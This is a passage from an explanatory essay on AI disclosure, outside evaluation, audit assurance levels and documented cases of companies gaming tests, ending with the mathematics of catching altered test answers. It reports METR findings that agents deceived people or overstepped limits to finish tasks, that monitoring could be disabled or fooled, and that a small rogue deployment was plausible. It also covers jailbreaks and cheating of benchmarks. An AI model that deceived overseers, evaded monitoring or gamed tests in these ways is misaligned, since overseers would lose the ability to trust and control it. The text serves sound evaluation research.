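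The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell in 2025, partly because the method changed. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the new information companies disclosed in them accounts for much of the rise. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and added companies that had never taken part. But part of the decline reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

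The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company can earn a point by publishing an alarming result, and Wan and colleagues generally also give a point when a company explains that a contract prevents it from answering. IBM's high score therefore shows that a developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but not that IBM's model is safer than Anthropic's.

The scores are relevant to the theory, because strong pressure to disclose would have left few companies near the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason to ask questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

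Refusals to take part were no easier to interpret. Of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted, seven declined and two never replied. One said that it wasn't an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, because the top scorer also sells to businesses.

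### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep some information secret, because a rival could use details of how a company trained its model, and a thief could use a precise description of how the company protects the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and add that most readers would need an expert to interpret them.

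A developer can often describe its precautions without compromising them. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclose how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google are among them, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose enough to meet the index's indicator for this with little or no loss of security.

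Test questions are harder to disclose safely, because a model can train on anything public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, in the model's training data were from the public training set. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the data had also included puzzles from the public test set. The reported scores were still informative, because they came from a separate set of puzzles that isn't fully public and that Anthropic hadn't trained on. If every puzzle had been public, readers would have had much less reason to trust the scores.

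But when the questions are secret, readers can't judge whether they were hard or relevant, and nobody else can repeat the test. The index gives its points for repeatable tests only when a developer releases its prompts, so a company that keeps its questions secret loses those points. A developer could reasonably compromise by giving the questions to an outside evaluator or by publishing them once it stops using them.

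Companies also withhold information for reasons that protect only themselves. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their training data, and Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose its developer to legal claims from people the model harms. A company that stays silent on its lawyers' advice may have a safe model, but the public still lacks the information.

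Redactions, or blacked-out passages in a published document, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's September card refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons behind a higher risk rating, but the public version of that report is redacted. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides the details of an attack or an embarrassing number. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public redacted audit reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators see the full text. Labelling each redaction with a reason would also help, because anyone with the full version could check whether the reason was true.

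### A record that can be proved false

When a developer publishes a risk rating, outsiders can compare it with what comes out later. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the rating for alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5. In its September card, Anthropic rated the risk "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change doesn't mean the earlier rating was dishonest, but because the ratings are public, anyone can ask what Anthropic knew in June.

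Readers can also check changes to published promises. A few days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reworded a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level of capability to cover only "all future frontier models", because that was what it had promised in an earlier card. Readers could compare the two cards and see that Anthropic had restored the original promise rather than weakened it.

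A company's disclosures are less useful when only the company holds the evidence that could disprove them. Without Anthropic's training records, an outsider would have struggled to prove that its statement about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was wrong. A vague statement, such as "we found no serious problems", is even harder to disprove, which makes it safer for a company that wants to avoid being caught.

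The most useful sentence Calder could add to a published test result is "we ran no other tests of this version." If Calder ran the test eight times and published only the best result, without mentioning the other seven, readers couldn't tell that those runs took place. Adding the sentence would then be a false statement, which an employee, an old email or a computing bill could expose. That risk would deter Calder from making the statement only if someone with the evidence were willing to come forward, and if being caught would hurt Calder more than losing the contract.

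## How outside evaluators test a model and a company

An outside evaluator can check some of the claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust, if the developer shows it more than it shows the public. Few organisations do this for the most advanced models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit whose tests Anthropic cites in its September card, mainly studies what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Updates* also list reviews of developers' risk reports and attempts to defeat the software developers use to monitor their own AI systems. Apollo Research looks for deception, particularly scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models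 before release, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) credit both with finding problems that developers then fixed.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the black-box access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues, though government institutes had sometimes seen internal documents. Some of the teams that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI got considerably more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside teams early versions of the model and letting biology and cybersecurity testers use it with and without its protections. Several teams could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Access like this depends on the developer's cooperation. METR did 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights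 anyone can download.

### From scope to publication

Before the laboratory tests Calder's model, it and Calder have to agree on the purpose of the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes three purposes. An evaluator can confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same claims with its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The laboratory might rerun Calder's test, attack the model however it likes, or lend Calder a chemist to help write the questions. The chemist would improve the test but give the bank little independent evidence, because Calder would still run the test.

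An evaluator can check a test by rerunning it or by reviewing its design, and the two methods catch different mistakes. A rerun can expose a bug in the grading software or a score that depends on small details of wording. A reviewer might notice from the documents alone that the questions measure knowledge of textbook microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, which a rerun won't reveal.

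OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, which would let anyone retrain it. To estimate what a criminal might achieve, the company first trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside organisations have the equipment and skills to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods and results instead. It changed the training process in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

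The contract then specifies what the evaluator may see, how it must protect that information and who may read the results. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, while METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. OpenAI also reserves the right to approve what its assessors publish, and its sample terms make the contract confidential.

Once it has access, the laboratory should record exactly which version it received, with which filters and instructions. It should also ask whether Calder will store its requests, since a developer could train on stored requests. OpenAI has given some testers "zero-data retention", under which it keeps no copy of their requests.

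Elicitation often depends on specialists. OpenAI had biology experts test their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that refuse nothing, and score how much the models' guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. These scores are informed guesses, because an expert may misjudge what a novice could do with the guidance.

Evaluators also have to look for reasons to distrust the scores. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. This revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though this added confidence depended on OpenAI telling the truth.

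Developers usually see the findings before the public does, which lets them correct errors and remove secrets. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025 and published its evaluation on 7 August. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the interim report. Sato said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

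An evaluator that sees the full text can also tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR asked for further evidence, both documents went through several revisions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report, it published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed after Anthropic planned revisions.

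Even a published review may give readers little evidence to check, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to publish its finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development*.

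### How much access is enough

Calder would probably rather give the laboratory a login to query its model than hand over the model's weights. Casper and colleagues consider this kind of black-box access insufficient. They point out that an evaluator with white-box access can use the model's internal values to search for attacks more efficiently. Records of how the developer built the model help the evaluator decide where to look.

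The Frontier Model Forum says the depth of a check should depend on the risk, how people will use the model and the evaluator's qualifications. It doesn't claim that black-box testing is always enough. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, confirming selected results from the developer's own tests may be enough. The Forum adds that exact replication takes a lot of time and computing power and can expose trade secrets, and that few outside organisations can yet do such work rigorously and securely.

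Matching the depth of the check to the risk makes sense for a model that can barely write working code. But developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold, so a developer that underestimates its model will also ask for too shallow a check. Outside evaluators would need deep access at least occasionally to find out whether developers' estimates are reliable.

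Developers have better reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator can work with a model's weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for white-box audits, and Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small team bound to secrecy examines confidential data in a controlled setting. Calder could similarly let the laboratory's staff work on its premises. That would protect Calder's secrets, though the laboratory would still need to hide its questions from Calder.

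### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the models' written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
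| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
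| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

If Calder ran its test eight times and reported the best run, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept its statement that there were no others. An AAL-2 auditor might find the other seven in the testing logs. If Calder had deliberately removed them from the logs, exposing them might require the records of computing use available at AAL-3.

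Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

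The main obstacles to the top two levels are technical rather than financial. At AAL-3, auditors must account for enough of a company's computing power to rule out large secret training runs, and they need cryptographic records linking each model to how the company trained it. Brundage and colleagues regard this as very difficult today. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a rich and determined cheat, so its auditors must also consider whether someone has tampered with the chips or the monitoring software. They would destroy sample chips to look for tampering and send in several teams that share no tools or staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

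Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This is fairer than assuming the worst about every unpublished test, because the auditor knows that the company refused a specific request.

One weakness of the scale is that it combines an audit's length, its depth and how much of the company it covers. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and access, but METR studied the pace of research, not whether Anthropic's filters work. A level is therefore more informative when applied to a particular conclusion than to a whole company.

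### How a correct finding can mislead

A laboratory could test Calder's chat model flawlessly and still give people the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which someone treats a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An evaluation timed for the announcement would have missed any harm during those weeks. Including unreleased models can also change a measurement. Anthropic had reported in its card for Haiku 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, but METR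 arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that the company hadn't released, according to Infobae.

"Configuration drift" means that the settings in use no longer match the ones the auditor tested, perhaps because the developer has added a tool or started sending some users to a different model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a related gap at Anthropic, whose filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An evaluator could have tested the filters on the public product during those 11 months and correctly reported that they worked, without learning anything about the contractors' chats.

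A system can also be unsafe even when each of its components is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional" safety. Calder's model might refuse to plan a break-in to a computer network, yet help with each of 20 innocent-looking steps when another program requests them one at a time. Judging a system by its components can also overstate the risk, since strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

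A "boundary mismatch" arises when a company protects its public service well but its research computers badly. The laboratory might find that nobody can get past Calder's filters, but a thief who steals the weights can run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That is right for claims about a company's overall risk, but the bank's contract covers a single product. A narrow test can serve the bank well if the laboratory limits its conclusion to what it tested and confirms that the bank uses the same version and settings.

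### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR tried out a broader kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, examines whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

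To judge what the agents were able to do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

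METR's evidence on motive came mainly from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately, and from cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, so its finding is harder to dismiss as a product of contrived tests.

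On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that it varied in quality and someone could disable or fool it. The most advanced models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks, which gave monitors something useful to read. Here METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. If a company had, the reasoning could look clear to a monitor without showing what the model was doing.

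METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and ran a second exercise from August to October.

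METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions. Companies could have non-public information about themselves removed or made anonymous. METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

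A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question.

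These compromises make the report a poor guide to which company is safest. They do less to weaken its overall conclusion, which is uncomfortable for all four companies. Most of the pressure on METR was to be lenient, so its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is easier to trust than its finding that large ones were not.

### Who decides what a result means

METR's findings did not require any company to change anything, and a government evaluator's findings may not either. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer the model to the public, relying on safeguards that block dangerous requests from users the company hasn't vetted.

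AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company said its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not verify how well that version worked, and OpenAI released the model.

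AISI's result raised the concern that a skilled team could find a new jailbreak in a working day. OpenAI's statement didn't address that concern, even if it was true, because it was about verified jailbreaks, which somebody has already found. The public would have had much better evidence that the repair worked if the same AISI experts had attacked the launch version for several days without success.

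In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim objects that OpenAI alone judged whether it had solved the problem, and that it had no obligation to listen to AISI. He adds that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. He doesn't claim that GPT-5.5 is dangerous. He accepts that the new safeguards may hold, and that OpenAI has other protections, such as banning accounts that trigger too many warnings.

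The bank could deal with this by requiring Calder, in their contract, to fix any serious failure the laboratory found and have the same laboratory test the fixed version before the bank's customers could use the model. That might delay the launch by days or weeks, so Calder would want a limit on how long the laboratory could take.

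## How developers have passed tests they should have failed

Sending Calder's repaired model back to the same laboratory protects the bank only if the model behaves there as it will for the bank's customers. Companies have found several ways to show testers something different from what customers get. Two of the clearest cases come from outside AI, where investigators had help from courts or internal company documents.

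### Recognising the test

US regulators approved new diesel cars based largely on a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed because their software detected the test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode, as Kovařík and colleagues recount in a list of tests that companies have undermined. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

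The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same wrong answer. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them, and published their measurements in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to fix the problem. California's regulator then found that the repaired cars still polluted too much. Volkswagen did not admit what the software did until September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

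In 2017 Volkswagen settled the question of intent by pleading guilty in a US court to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice. The affected American models went back to 2009, so road tests of a few cars bought from ordinary dealers could have exposed the software years earlier.

Developers can also program software to change its behavior after testing ends. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after an update that HP had programmed to take effect months later. Even a very realistic test in the first month would have missed this. Evaluators can only catch this kind of change by testing again later.

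### Cleaning up where the regulator looks

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked out how regulators were testing the company, so it didn't need software to recognise the test. Reuters (2025) reconstructed the episode from internal documents. In 2024, scam ads on both platforms had upset Japanese regulators, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue. The regulators were judging Meta's progress in reducing scam ads by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads.

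Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often used to search for scam ads. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the ad library and from the platforms. Eventually they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator told a news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Japan might have made the same decision without the clean-up, which was only part of Meta's response.

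Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He has a point, since each deletion left one fewer ad for people to fall for. But regulators could no longer use the search results to get a rough idea of the total, because the results now showed only how well Meta had dealt with the searches it was watching. If 10,000 scam ads were running in Japan and Meta deleted the 500 that popular searches would find, those searches would find none while 95% of the scam ads were still running.

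Meta's staff wrote in company documents that they wanted to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". This is strong evidence that they meant to change what regulators saw, although it is not a court ruling, and Meta denies misleading anyone.

The regulators could have noticed sooner by searching for unusual terms or asking for a random sample of all ads. They could also have used evidence from outside the library. Taiwan, for example, has built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and a portal where citizens can report fraud. Stone said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. Such a fall would be better evidence of improvement than an empty search page, though outsiders would have to trust Meta's count. Meta has extended the Japanese method to other countries, and for each one it has a list of keywords that regulators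 might search for.

### Entering a different model

In April 2025, Meta promoted a new model with a score that a different version of the model had earned. The score came from LMArena, a website now called Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. The ranking measures which answers people prefer rather than safety, but many developers and customers use it to compare models.

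Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could download Maverick but not the experimental version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. In these, the experimental model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted the scores for style, the model dropped from second to fifth. The version Meta released ranked 32nd.

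The fall from 2nd to 32nd probably makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that models with adjacent ranks often have very similar scores, and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, ranks the model 15th of the 101 the institute was tracking at the time of release. But customers who chose Maverick because it ranked second on LMArena still got a different model from the one that had held that rank.

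Meta said in its announcement that it had used a special version. It is less clear whether it meant to mislead. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters, but The Verge noted that the entry didn't explicitly break the site's rules. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

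Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ...", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun may not have had first-hand knowledge, because he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

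LMArena could have avoided the problem by testing the downloadable model before it published a rank. Its rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must offer the model on the site and confirm in writing that it will release an identical one. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This gives developers a reason to be honest, but Arena would need technical checks to know whether the two models were identical.

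### Publishing the best of many attempts

Meta had also tested many other models on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unreleased Meta variants and 10 from Google competing under anonymous names in a sample of comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025. LMArena let developers test models privately and published scores only for models that became publicly available.

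Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, their scores would have differed, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%.

The average error of the top scorer takes one more step. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a variant's score is less than z standard deviations above its true level, and let φ(z) be the height of the bell curve at z. All 27 scores fall below z with probability Φ(z)²⁷, so the best score has an average error of

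∫ z × 27 × Φ(z)²⁶ × φ(z) dz ≈ 2.0

standard deviations. A developer that publishes only the best of 27 equally good variants should therefore expect to overstate its model by about 2σ, without changing a single vote.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is just under 11 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 21 points. A gain that size could change a model's rank, because four other models finished between the two copies, which were only 17 points apart.

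LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference between the copies. LMArena is right, which is why publishing only the higher score would be misleading. LMArena estimates that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so this estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is compatible with the estimate from the copies if LMArena assumed more votes per model than the copies received, since noise shrinks as votes accumulate.

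LMArena's objection to the larger gains in the paper's simulation is stronger, because those gains depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed scores would vary. The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for testing 20 in another.

LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes come in. The speed depends on what LMArena does with the old votes. If it pools 3,000 votes from the private test with 3,000 new ones, half the overstatement remains on average, and reducing it to a tenth of its original size takes 27,000 new votes. Discarding the votes that the developer used to choose its model would remove the bias immediately. Either way, the developer may have finished its launch publicity before the score settles.

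In practice, the variants usually differ, so trying several is a sensible way to find a good one. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Nine other models scored between them. Some of a gap like that may be real improvement, but readers who see only the winning score can't tell how much is luck.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they haven't shown that Meta chose its entry by score or that it intended to deceive anyone. Gabriel's remark about custom variants came before the paper and doesn't address whether Meta chose its entry this way. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues think only some developers knew this. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere,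 a competitor of Meta's, and they acknowledge that Cohere enters its own models on the site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends making every score permanent and public, so that readers can see when a model was the best of 27 and allow for it. It also suggests limiting private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Publishing the best of three would overstate a model's score by about 0.85 standard deviations. Arena has adopted neither measure. Its 2026 rules still allow developers to test several private variants and withdraw one during testing, though Arena labels a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

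Selection could do even more harm in a pass-or-fail test. A model that just misses the requirement in Calder's contract has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure. If Calder made 27 such versions and tested each on a separate set of 3,000 requests, the chance that at least one passed would be about 75%. Calder could then sell that version and truthfully say that it had passed.

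### Seeing the questions in advance

A developer can also gain an unfair advantage if it knows a test's questions. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI kept unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

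Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to do so. It also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development in any way, and said it did not download them until long after it had settled the training data.

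The disclosure included no evidence that OpenAI had misused the problems, so it would be unfair to treat this case like Volkswagen's. But outsiders had no good way to know what the 25% meant. A developer that has the questions can benefit without training on them, for instance by writing similar practice problems or choosing the version of a model that scores best on them. McAleese's denial covered these possibilities too, but only OpenAI had the records to confirm it.

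When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that o3 had memorised answers in December, because the released model was a different version and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems. OpenAI may also have given the December version more computing power.

Epoch AI responded to the criticism by creating a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions it would not share with OpenAI. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these. But with so few problems, the comparison can only detect a large advantage. If a model solved 25% of 250 other problems, it would be expected to solve 12 or 13 of the 50, and a lower score could plausibly be due to chance unless it was about six or fewer. The holdout would also have been more useful in December 2024, when an independent result on problems OpenAI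 had never seen could have accompanied the announcement.

### What the companies knew

In each of these cases, the company knew when the test would take place or what it would contain. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory routine, and Meta's staff knew which words regulators were likely to type. On LMArena, Meta chose which models to enter and could see their scores before the public did. OpenAI had the test problems and most of the answers. This knowledge made cheating possible and left honest results open to doubt, though it doesn't prove that a company cheated.

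AI developers often have the same advantage in official tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's ad library as a warning and observes that companies usually know about a regulator's audit in advance or can easily detect it. Calder would know the dates of the laboratory's test and could usually see the requests, so it might need to alter only a few answers to pass.

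## Detecting a developer who alters answers during a test

Most of the mathematics on altered answers concerns classifiers, models that sort each case into one of a few categories, because yes-or-no answers are easy to count. Suppose Calder also sells the bank a model that approves or declines loan applications. The contract requires that approval rates for two groups of applicants, A and B, differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The laboratory sends Calder a set of applications and calculates the gap from the answers. Calder knows its model would fail and can change any answer before the laboratory sees it.

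### How many answers Calder has to change

The laboratory sends 200 applications from each group. The model approves 112 from group A (56%) and 100 from group B (50%), so the gap is 6 percentage points, one more than the contract allows. If Calder changes one of group A's approvals to a refusal, that group's rate falls by 1/200, or half a point, so two changes reduce the gap to 5 points and the model passes.

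When the groups differ in size, changes in the smaller one have more effect, because each application is a larger share of the total. Call the true gap d, the tolerance ε and the number of applications from the smaller group n_min. One change can reduce the gap by at most 1/n_min, so Calder has to make at least

(d − ε) × n_min

changes, rounded up. Godinot and colleagues (2026) derive this bound and point out that unbalanced tests are easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from the smaller group, Calder could pass by changing a single answer. A longer test doesn't make cheating any more conspicuous, either. With 40,000 balanced applications Calder would have to change 200 answers, which is still 1 in 200.

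### Canaries

To catch these changes, the laboratory can include canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows. It might have learned them by sending the same applications through the model's public service a week earlier. If Calder's answer to a canary differs from the known one, the laboratory has evidence of tampering.

Suppose Calder changes m of the n answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised. A given canary then exposes Calder with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one of k canaries does so is

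1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With 5 canaries and q = 0.8, the probability of detecting a developer who changes 2 of 400 answers is 1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵, or about 2%. Reaching 95% would take about 750 canaries, more than the number of questions in the test.

Even this may be optimistic, because the formula treats the canaries as independent. If the laboratory took them all from one public dataset, Calder might recognise them all at once. Calder could also cause a mismatch innocently, by updating the model during the week between the two answers.

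Canaries are much more likely to catch a developer that changes many answers. If Calder had to alter 40 of the 400, five canaries would catch it about a third of the time and 20 would catch it about 80% of the time. The laboratory therefore wants to force Calder to make more changes.

### Hiding which answers the laboratory reads

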